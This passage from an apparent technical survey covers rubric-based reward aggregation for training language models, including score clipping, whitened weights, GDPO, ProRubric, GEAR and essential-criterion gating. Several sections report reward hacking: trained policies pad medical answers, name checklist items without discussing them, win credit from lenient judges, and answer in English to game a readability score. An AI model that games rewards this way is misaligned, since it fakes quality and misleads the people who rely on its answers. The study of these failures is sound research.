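| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9 → 12.4 | 13.5 → 12.6 | 2.3 → 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9 → 79.1 | 85.1 → 82.5 | 62.8 → 62.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0 → 22.0 | 36.1 → 30.6 | 17.2 → 17.9 |

Accuracy fell in ten of the twelve cases, and each of the two increases amounted to four groups out of 565. (Binary verdicts do badly throughout partly because they produce many ties, which this measure counts as errors.)

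Accuracy falls because dividing by the gain also rescales the residual. If one criterion has a gain of 2, another has a gain of 10, and the residuals of both have a standard deviation of 2, the division changes the standard deviations to 1 and 0.2. The criterion with the lower gain, which the judge assesses less reliably, therefore adds more noise.

We can also calculate what the multipliers should be. If the criteria are independent and half of the responses meet each one, the multiplier that best predicts the number of criteria met is

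$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\Delta_k^2 + 4\sigma_k^2},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the residual. This gives 0.10 for the weak criterion and 0.09 for the strong one, so leaving the raw scores alone is almost ideal. Equalizing would use 0.5 and 0.1. A large gain is partly a sign that the judge can reliably tell whether a response meets the criterion, in which case some of the extra influence is deserved.

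### Limiting extreme scores

Fan and colleagues therefore leave moderate differences in place and limit only the extremes. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, pools the scores that a group of responses received on all criteria. It then splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimizes the total distance of the scores from their cluster's median. The two medians become the limits, and any score outside them moves to the nearest limit. In the blood-test example, the limits are −1.5 and 1.5, and clipping restores the correct order. The method needs no labels and recalculates the limits for every group.

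Clipping raised the share of correctly ordered groups by 0.5 to 5.1 percentage points for both judges on both datasets. Among roughly 6,000 pairs with a nonzero imbalance term, it corrected the order of 74 and made the order of 35 incorrect. In 58 of the corrected pairs, the imbalance term had favoured the worse response. Most of the benefit came from clipping high scores. Across all settings, clipping only high scores ordered 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, and clipping low scores as well raised this to 1,007.

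The effect on policy training was much larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 criteria each. On WritingBench, a test of long-form writing, the untrained model scored 43.3. Training raised this to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores. Probabilities produced a better policy than raw scores despite ranking responses worse in three of the four settings, so better ranking cannot fully explain the gains. GRPO also uses the size of reward differences, so one extreme score can dominate a group's advantages unless the reward uses probabilities or clipped scores.

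Setting weights by importance does not reliably solve the problem. PointRubric gives its hard requirements a weight of 3 and its soft ones a weight of 1. Fan and colleagues ranked responses by these weighted totals and then used the same weights to calculate the reward. Compared with equal weights, this raised accuracy in four of ten settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two. A weight multiplies the judge's errors on a criterion as well as its correct judgements.

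### Counting the same quality twice

Criteria on identical scales can still distort the total if several of them measure the same thing. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, analyse this by treating each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two responses is better. Let $Y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, depending on which response really is better. The vote of criterion $k$ is

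$$V_k = \mu_k Y + Z_k,$$

where $\mu_k > 0$ measures how informative the criterion is and $Z_k$ is noise with mean zero. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the noise. With weights $a$, the total vote has an average of $(a \cdot \mu)\,Y$ and a noise variance of $a^\top \Sigma a$. It picks the wrong response only if the noise outweighs the average. If the noise has no heavier tails than a normal distribution, a standard tail bound gives

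$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(a \cdot \mu)^2}{2\,a^\top \Sigma\, a}\right).$$

When all criteria are equally informative and equally noisy, and every pair of noise terms has correlation $\rho$, the bound shows how little repetition adds. In that case, $K$ equally weighted criteria are worth as much as

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten criteria are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

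The weights that minimize the bound are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but calculating $\mu$ requires labelled preferences. Shen and colleagues instead use whitened weights, proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This is equivalent to transforming the scores so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then weighting them equally. These weights are optimal if all the whitened scores are equally informative.

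Two criteria can be almost the same, such as "gives a safe dose" and "recommends a dose that is not dangerous", while a third is independent of both. For this case, the table shows the pair's total weight when the third criterion has a weight of 1 and all three have the same variance. The last column assumes that all three are equally informative.

| Correlation within the pair | Uniform weights | Whitened weights | Optimal weights |
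|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| Approaching 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

As the two criteria become identical, the optimal weighting counts them as one, but whitening removes only about three fifths of their excess weight. Whitened weights would be optimal here only if each near-duplicate were 1.41 times as informative as the third criterion, and being near-duplicates is no reason to expect that.

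A single duplicate does little harm, however, and careful weighting matters most when a rubric is very repetitive. If the noise has variance 1 and $\mu_k = 1$ for every criterion, the ratio $(a \cdot \mu)^2 / a^\top \Sigma\, a$ with one duplicate is 1.80 for uniform weights, 1.94 for whitened weights and 2 for optimal weights. With ten copies of one criterion beside the independent one, the values are 1.20, 1.57 and 2.

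When $\Sigma$ is estimated without labels, whitening can reduce the weight of criteria that agree because they are right. As with halo, the correlation alone does not show why the criteria agree.

### How much of the improvement comes from weighting

Shen and colleagues combine whitened weights with recursive rubric decomposition, a method for writing better criteria. A language model first proposes criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most responses meet does little to distinguish them. One filter removes criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's, and another removes criteria that overlap substantially with existing ones. The process stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On average, a rubric grows from about 7 criteria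 to about 20.

The researchers tested the method on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error. GPT-4o wrote the criteria and judged the responses.

| Rubric | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 42.9 |
| Criteria written with sample responses | 66.8 |
| Recursive decomposition, uniform weights | 70.0 |
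| Recursive decomposition, weights from a language model | 72.4 |
| Recursive decomposition, whitened weights | 73.3 |

Whitening accounts for 3.3 of the 17.7 points gained over using no rubric, and for about a ninth of the 30.4 points gained over naive criteria. Most of the gain over naive criteria came from showing the model sample responses before it wrote the criteria. Whitening scored 0.9 points higher than weights that a language model assigned, a difference of about three pairs out of 350.

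The small benefit of whitened weights seems real, since they beat uniform ones by 2.5 to 3.7 points with both judges on both benchmarks. The gap was widest, at 6.8 points, when the search continued until the filters had rejected 20 proposals. This fits the idea that longer searches produce more correlated criteria. But the choice of sample responses mattered more than the weights. Accuracy with uniform weights fell from 70.0 to 54.3 percent when the samples came from GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B, with none from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

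Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, calculate weights during policy training from the current group of responses. A judge compares every pair of responses on every criterion, which gives each response a win rate per criterion. A criterion's weight is then proportional to

$$\sigma_k \sum_{l \ne k} (1 - \rho_{kl}),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of its rescaled win rates and $\rho_{kl}$ is their correlation with those for criterion $l$. The method then mixes these weights with the ones written into the rubric. With three criteria of equal spread, the formula gives two identical criteria a combined weight of 1, the same as the optimum. The correction weakens as the list grows, because the sum then contains more terms for unrelated criteria. With five criteria the duplicates have a combined weight of 1.5, and with ten it is 1.78.

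A model trained with the mixed weights averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 for the rubric's own weights and 61.5 for weights adjusted for spread but not correlation. Comparing responses in pairs takes more judge calls than scoring each one separately. A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, so a rubric of three to five criteria needs 84 to 140 calls per prompt instead of 24 to 40. Asking for all the verdicts on a pair in one call reduces this to 28 calls but lowers the benchmark average to 62.2.

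### When repetition is a sign of importance

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a second, similar criterion can be a sign of importance rather than redundancy. They ask a language model to write criteria from the point of view of a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, then delete only criteria with exactly the same wording. They reason that if several roles independently ask for the same thing, merging their requests could give it too little influence.

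With a small Qwen model, the JudgeBench score was 55.1 percent when the five roles wrote the criteria and 45.1 percent when a single generic role wrote criteria five times. This shows that different perspectives are useful, but not that near-duplicates should remain, since both versions deleted only exact copies.

The argument also depends on how independent the roles are. If five physicians separately mention the safe dose, that is good evidence that it matters, but if the five roles are one language model with different instructions, their agreement may reflect what the model tends to write about. Developers could still use the agreement without double counting by merging similar criteria and deliberately raising the weight of the merged one. The weight would then reflect a decision about importance rather than how many versions of the criterion remained in the rubric.

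### Making up for a failed critical criterion

Even with duplicates removed and scales matched, a response could still make up for a dangerous dose with points from other criteria, as response A did in the bicarbonate example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures what happens when a policy learns to exploit this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

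Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy produced a response of almost 11,000 characters that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The incentive was already visible before training. The researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, which is not a clear effect because paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point.

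Their remedy, ProRubric, divides the rubric into two to five blocks that correspond to stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. A block earns its full weight if the response satisfies every criterion in it, and nothing otherwise. With $\tilde a_g$ for the total weight of the criteria in block $g$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_g \tilde a_g \prod_{k \in g} c_k}{\sum_g \tilde a_g}.$$

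This changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a block has three equally weighted criteria, which the policy currently meets with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. In a plain sum, a small increase in any of these probabilities raises the expected reward by the increase times a third of the block's weight. In the conjunctive version, if the criteria are independent, it raises the expected reward by the increase times the block's weight times the probability that the response meets the other two criteria. That probability is 0.81 for the difficult criterion and 0.18 for each easy one.

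ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each block, so that a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care, voids the block's credit. The table compares ProRubric with other ways of using the same criteria.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Blocks of the original criteria | 34.9 | 33.8 |
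| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each block | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single block | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall rating of the original list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing the weights did not help, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Partial credit and a single overall rating worked as well as requiring every criterion in a group to be met, so that strict requirement is probably not what matters. In all three versions, no criterion earns points alone. None of the versions came close to the untrained model's appropriateness, perhaps because the group scores are still added together and longer answers can satisfy more groups.

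In the experiment, the judge reads a whole block of criteria and returns one verdict, so some of the improvement may come from evaluating related criteria together rather than from the change in formula. Multiplying separate verdicts on the original criteria would isolate the effect of the formula.

ProRubric needs only one extra generation step per prompt, before training begins, but its rewards are coarser. With a single block, all responses received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled groups, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups. The benefit also depends on the subject. Under a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. On ResearchQA, where broad coverage is part of the goal, ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum.

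### Credit without a prerequisite

Some criteria are valuable only if the response also meets another criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* represents these dependencies as a graph, where an arrow from criterion $j$ to criterion $i$ means that $i$ depends on $j$. A retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ sets how much credit for $i$ remains if the response fails $j$. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if $j$ determines whether $i$ applies at all. For instance, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice.

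The method, GEAR, starts from the judge's probability $p_i$ that the response meets criterion $i$ and reduces it according to the criteria that $i$ depends on:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \to i} \big(q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big).$$

The weighted sum then uses $q_i$ in place of $p_i$. In the bicarbonate rubric, the safe dose is a strong prerequisite for explaining why the first correction is partial. If the judge gives the explanation a probability of 0.9 and the safe dose 0.1, the explanation counts as $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2)$, or about 0.25.

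In policy training with Qwen2.5-7B, GEAR averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for a plain sum. Hard gating, which uses the same graph but removes all credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails, averaged 64.0. The placement of the graph's arrows matters, since rearranging them randomly did slightly worse than using no graph on HealthBench. But a graph isn't always necessary. Writing each prerequisite into the wording of the dependent criterion and keeping the plain sum raised the average to 69.9, more than half of GEAR's improvement over the plain sum alone.

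Some credit and penalties count even though a prerequisite failed. GEAR reduced their average from 0.092 to 0.003 of a rubric's positive weight, but it also removed a lot of valid credit. When the judge considered a criterion and its prerequisite both met, GEAR kept only 27 percent of the credit and hard gating kept 19 percent. One reason is that every doubtful prerequisite further up the chain reduces the credit again. On a smaller set of cases that people labelled, GEAR kept 65 percent and hard gating kept 23 percent.

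The calculation takes about 4 milliseconds per response, and a language model builds the graph only once per rubric. Human annotators considered 92 percent of 180 sampled arrows valid, but they did not check for dependencies the graphs had missed. GEAR can only reduce credit, so it cannot represent criteria that are alternatives to each other.

### Gating on essential criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for questions about images. It marks some criteria as essential and sets the reward to zero if a response fails any of them or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise, the reward is the usual weighted sum. Additional criteria can therefore raise the reward only for responses that pass the essential check.

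Their models scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models trained only on automatically checked final answers. The comparison does not isolate the gate's effect, because the method also introduces rubrics and a different way of scoring them.

A gate increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails an essential criterion 5 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect response to a rubric with five essential criteria receives zero 23 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues reduce such errors by having a program check the criteria that have a definite answer.

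The gate can also interact badly with rescaling. Yu and colleagues stretch the scores on each criterion within a group so that small differences become visible. If every response in the group passes a criterion but their scores differ, the lowest score becomes 0.5, which counts as only partly met. If one response scores 0.9 on two essential criteria and every other response in the group scores 0.99 on them, the first response would receive a total reward of zero.

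The bicarbonate rubric shows how differently these rules can score the same verdicts. Responses A to D come from the original example. Response E applies the formula correctly to the right patient data and explains why the first correction should be partial, but then recommends the full 780 mEq. The gate requires only the safe dose. The two blocks are the calculation (formula and patient data) and the treatment (dose, explanation and caution). The graph has one arrow, from the dose to the explanation.

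| Rule | A: unsafe dose | B: safe dose only | C: nearly complete | D: safe dose, no formula | E: unsafe dose, good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Two blocks | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Graph | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The weighted sum ranks E above D, despite E's dangerous dose. The graph corrects this by discounting E's explanation, but it leaves A above B because A's calculation does not depend on its recommendation. Only the gate puts both unsafe responses at the bottom. The gate would be much less useful if the formula were essential too, because B and D would then receive zero and only C would score above zero.

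Scoring by blocks gives the worst result in this example. C, the nearly complete response, gets the same reward as the two dangerous ones because it misses one minor criterion and loses credit for the entire treatment block. Moving the dose into the calculation block would change the rewards to 0.68 for C and zero for every other response.

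## Which criteria lose when a policy is trained on the combined score

The rules for combining verdicts determine which response in a group scores highest. Policy training repeats that comparison over thousands of prompts, and the policy shifts towards whatever raises the total most easily. A quality can get worse during training because its criteria have too little influence on the total, the rubric doesn't mention it, the judge gives credit that responses haven't earned, or the task forces a trade-off. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it matters which ones an experiment can rule out.

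### Winning on one reward and winning on both

In the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better response scores higher on one reward or on both. GDPO, their alternative, normalizes each reward within the group before adding the results. The table compares the two methods, using the sample standard deviation.

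| Total rewards | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under GDPO, a response that wins on both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that wins on a single reward. GDPO then rescales advantages across the whole batch of prompts rather than within each group, which preserves this difference.

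GDPO does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses by summing rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two of three responses earn only the first reward and the other earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. The paper states that GDPO's advantages would differ from zero, but they are also zero, because each response earns exactly one of the two rewards and the normalized values cancel.

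Normalizing each reward also changes how much influence it has. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed this for that reason in *MO-GRPO*. They prove that when rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the GRPO advantage is $\sigma_k/\sigma$, the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing them separately makes both correlations 0.71.

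In a test on translation from English into Japanese, three language models were trained with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO made all three more readable and less accurate. In one example, a model answered in simple English and scored 0.99 for readability. Normalizing each reward kept accuracy at or above its original level in all three models. The unequal influence of the two rewards explains why accuracy fell under GRPO, but the English answer scored well because of an error in the readability measure, which was meant for Japanese and should not reward English text.

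When criteria are scored 0 or 1, normalizing each one separately gives rare verdicts more influence. If a share $p$ of the group meets a criterion, the normalized scores for meeting and failing it differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The difference is 2 when half the group meets the criterion and 4.1 when only one response in 16 does. This helps the policy learn a difficult criterion, but it also amplifies a judge's mistake about a single response.

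### How much separate normalization helps

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model must call the right functions in the right format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also distinguish one win from two, but the resulting models never produced the correct format.

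*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) later found smaller gains from GDPO when training models of four sizes to write code with seven rewards. GDPO and GRPO differed by less than 0.2 points on average at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points better at the largest. The paper's own method did best at every size, beating GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. It keeps GRPO's summed reward and changes only the divisor, which it calculates from the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances. All responses in a group share that divisor, so the method changes how strongly each prompt affects training but not which response it favours. Its gains over GRPO therefore didn't require a new balance between criteria within a group.

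Equal influence can also be the wrong goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of annotated training logs, describes four GDPO variants that all failed to beat a single reward built around correctness. It attributes the first failure, which used five separately normalized rewards, to a diluted correctness signal. One of the other runs ended when it ran out of memory, so not every failure is evidence against GDPO.

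### Short wrong answers and long correct ones

A hard criterion can lose to an easy one even after normalization. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 training steps, the models learned to keep their answers short while their accuracy fell. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference.

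The plain sum gives 1 point to both a short wrong answer and a long correct one. Liu and colleagues therefore tried giving the length reward only when the answer was correct. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult math competition.

| Training | Correct (%) | Over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
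| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

A program computed the two rewards, which covered both measured qualities, so neither a lenient judge nor an unrewarded quality can explain the loss of accuracy. The remaining explanations are the way the rewards were combined and a real trade-off between accuracy and length. With GDPO and the conditional reward, the model became more accurate than before training while writing far fewer long answers, so much of the apparent trade-off came from how the rewards were combined. Some of it may be real, since GDPO without the condition produced even shorter but less accurate answers.

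Difficult criteria also seem to lose under ordinary rubric rewards. Yazdani and colleagues estimate a response's quality from its verdicts, accounting for each criterion's difficulty and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. Their policy scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with GRPO on the summed reward. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points.

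### Conciseness falls while the total rises

When a rubric has dozens of criteria, the total reward can hide such losses. To find them, *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps on 6,400 prompts in each of three domains: chat, science and medicine. GPT-4.1 mini judged the responses.

Criteria differ from prompt to prompt, so GPT-5.4 assigned each one to a broader dimension. For chat, the dimensions were instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. A response's score on a dimension is the weighted share of that dimension's criteria it meets. The total reward is the average of these scores, weighted by each dimension's share of the rubric.

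In chat, the total rose throughout training while the score for communication style stagnated. Because the dimensions overlap, the researchers also calculated what each one adds to the others. They used Cholesky whitening, which puts the dimensions in order and replaces each score $v_p$ with

$$u_p = \frac{v_p - \beta_p \cdot v_{<p}}{\tau_p}.$$

$v_{<p}$ contains the scores on all earlier dimensions, $\beta_p$ contains the coefficients that best predict $v_p$ from those scores, and $\tau_p$ is the standard deviation of the prediction error. The whitened scores for communication style and factual reliability clearly fell.

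A whitened score can fall even when the quality it measures has not. Suppose two dimensions have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The second whitened score is then $(v_2 - 0.6\,v_1)/0.8$. If $v_1$ rises by 1 during training and $v_2$ stays the same, this score falls by 0.75. The scores also depend on the order of the dimensions, because the formula adjusts each dimension only for those before it. The whitened results therefore show that factual reliability fell behind what the other dimensions predicted, but responses did not necessarily become less factual.

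There is direct evidence that conciseness loses. When Xia and colleagues trained a policy on whitened scores, its responses became padded with redundant or irrelevant content. The original scores on the conciseness criteria, which make up a third of the weight of communication style, fell steadily. Average response length grew from 3,744 at step 400 to 5,180 at step 600.

On Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, the policy's score rose from 61.75 to a peak of 70.79 and then declined. It averaged 67.41 over steps 400 to 600, still above its starting point.

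### Giving each dimension equal influence

The first remedy from Xia and colleagues, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), applies GDPO's idea to dimensions. It normalizes the scores on each dimension within the group, averages them with equal weights over the dimensions a prompt's rubric covers, and then normalizes that average. The table compares average scores over the last 200 steps.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Ordinary rubric reward | FRDA |
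|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 61.75 | 67.41 | 72.46 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.65 | 79.56 | 83.16 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.36 | 40.71 | 49.70 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.59 | 53.76 | 55.68 |

FRDA's gains likely come from the new balance between dimensions. The gain was smallest in medicine, where the original weights were most even. Slower training doesn't explain the gains, since the total rubric reward rose about as fast as before. A larger advantage for responses that win on every dimension doesn't explain them either, because FRDA's second normalization within the group would turn 1.41 back into 0.71 in the example with two responses.

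Equal weights without normalization lowered the Arena-Hard average to 64.76. To see why, suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one about style and nine about content, and each response meets each criterion independently with probability one half. The style score then has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the content score, averaged over its nine criteria, has a standard deviation of 0.17. Content contributes three times as much variation as style when all ten criteria are summed, but giving the two scores equal weight reverses that ratio. Normalizing the scores first makes their contributions equal.

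These results suggest that conciseness fell partly because some criteria had more influence than others. A trade-off between conciseness and the other criteria may also contribute, because responses kept getting longer under FRDA, from 3,279 at step 400 to 4,496 at step 600. But a completely unavoidable trade-off would not explain why FRDA produced shorter responses with about the same rubric reward and better Arena-Hard scores.

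Some of the measured decline in conciseness may come from the judge. It evaluated all of a prompt's criteria in one call, so its verdict on conciseness could depend on what it had just written about other criteria. Responses also got longer, and that measurement does not depend on the judge, so judging error is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Evaluating the saved responses again with one criterion per call would show how much it explains.

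### Adding what the rubric leaves out

A single prompt's rubric covers only two to five dimensions, and balancing them cannot add the ones it leaves out. Xia and colleagues' second remedy, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), adds the score of a reward model trained on general preferences. Putting this score last in the Cholesky whitening removes the part of it that the rubric's dimensions predict linearly. The remainder counts as one more dimension.

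| Training reward | Late Arena-Hard average |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.41 |
| Preference model only | 77.08 |
| Sum of rubric and preference rewards | 78.12 |
| FRDA with preference as an extra dimension | 78.13 |
| RSDC | 79.58 |

The preference model alone improved the result by 9.67 points, almost twice as much as FRDA did. This suggests that the chat rubrics leave out a lot of what Arena-Hard measures. The gain may also be large because the preference model and the benchmark are both about general preferences in chat. Whitening added only about 1.5 points to the corresponding version of FRDA, and it changed the rubric's dimensions as well as the preference score. The researchers tested RSDC only on chat, so it is unclear whether general preferences would fill gaps in medical or scientific rubrics.

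### Stronger judges reduce the loss

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) started from unearned credit in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different developers formed a reference panel. The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of verdicts in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science.

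Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it did not rise, staying between 15 and 28 percent. Both judges typically erred in similar ways: they accepted part of a compound requirement, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

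Overall quality, rated from 1 to 7 without a rubric, also fell less with the better judge. It dropped by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Judge error therefore seems to explain more than half of the decline in these runs, though each setting had only one trained policy.

### More complete answers with more errors

With the strong judge, only a disagreement about what makes a good answer remained. Judges that used the medical rubrics preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts, while the same models without a rubric preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent. The table shows the panel's ratings without a rubric.

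| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues connect these losses to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria that require correct statements or rule out unwanted content made up 8.6 percent. During training, responses nearly tripled in length. The share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share met in the other group fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

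Correctness scores may have fallen mostly because the policy made more claims, not because each claim became less reliable, though the extra false claims are still harmful to patients. The rating instructions tie the score to the number of false claims, with one or two errors earning a 5 and three or four earning a 3. A longer answer can therefore score lower even if the same proportion of its claims is wrong. As responses met more presence criteria over the course of training, they tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but their error rate barely changed (−0.01).

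Missing criteria and unequal weights are both plausible causes here. The rubrics contained some criteria against errors and unwanted content but gave them little weight. The researchers did not retrain the policy with more of these criteria or higher weights on them, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

Judge interference is less likely to explain the contrast. All judges evaluated the full list of criteria in one call, but on a medical sample, evaluating criteria in separate calls changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points. However, that sample contained answers from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained on a judge's scores.

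### Whether the trade-off was necessary

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in medicine and tested more of the possible causes. As described earlier, grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Neither missing criteria nor a real trade-off can explain that recovery, because the criteria and the task stayed the same.

Halving the response limit made answers 42 percent shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1, so length alone did not cause the drop in appropriateness either. The methods ranked nearly the same under a judge from another developer. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

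Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses from the same rubric dataset raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3 and coverage by about 9 points. This is the clearest evidence that the trade-off between the two is avoidable. The same small model could learn to improve on both, but reinforcement learning with the weighted sum did not produce that result.

Unearned credit probably contributed too. When the researchers added correct and relevant material that no criterion asked for, the reward rose by 10.8 to 22.7 points, depending on the subject, though a strict judge would have little reason to credit it. The policy therefore has an incentive to pad its answers even when the rubric does not ask for more detail.

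### Rewarding a different part of the rubric at each step

A fixed rubric lets a policy rely on the same shortcut at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent this by removing a random share $f$ of the criteria from the reward each time, always keeping at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced list, so their rewards stay comparable. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

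Let $\delta_{ik}$ be the amount by which response $i$'s verdict on criterion $k$ differs from the group's average, and let $u_i = \sum_k a_k \delta_{ik}$ be the response's total lead over the group before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If each criterion drops out independently, the lead $\tilde u_i$ on the reduced rubric satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u_i] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\tilde u_i) = f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2\,\delta_{ik}^2.$$

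On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same factor, so it doesn't correct unequal weights. It also adds noise, especially to a lead that depends on one criterion. With $f = 0.5$, a lead of 1 from a single criterion becomes 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If ten criteria contribute 0.1 each, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.16. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from improvements spread over many criteria than from improvements on a few. Yang and colleagues regard this as motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of its results.

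GPT-4o-mini judged the responses of Qwen3 models of three sizes during training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained models' responses to new prompts. The table gives Sonnet's average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and test | No dropout | 30 percent dropout | 50 percent dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
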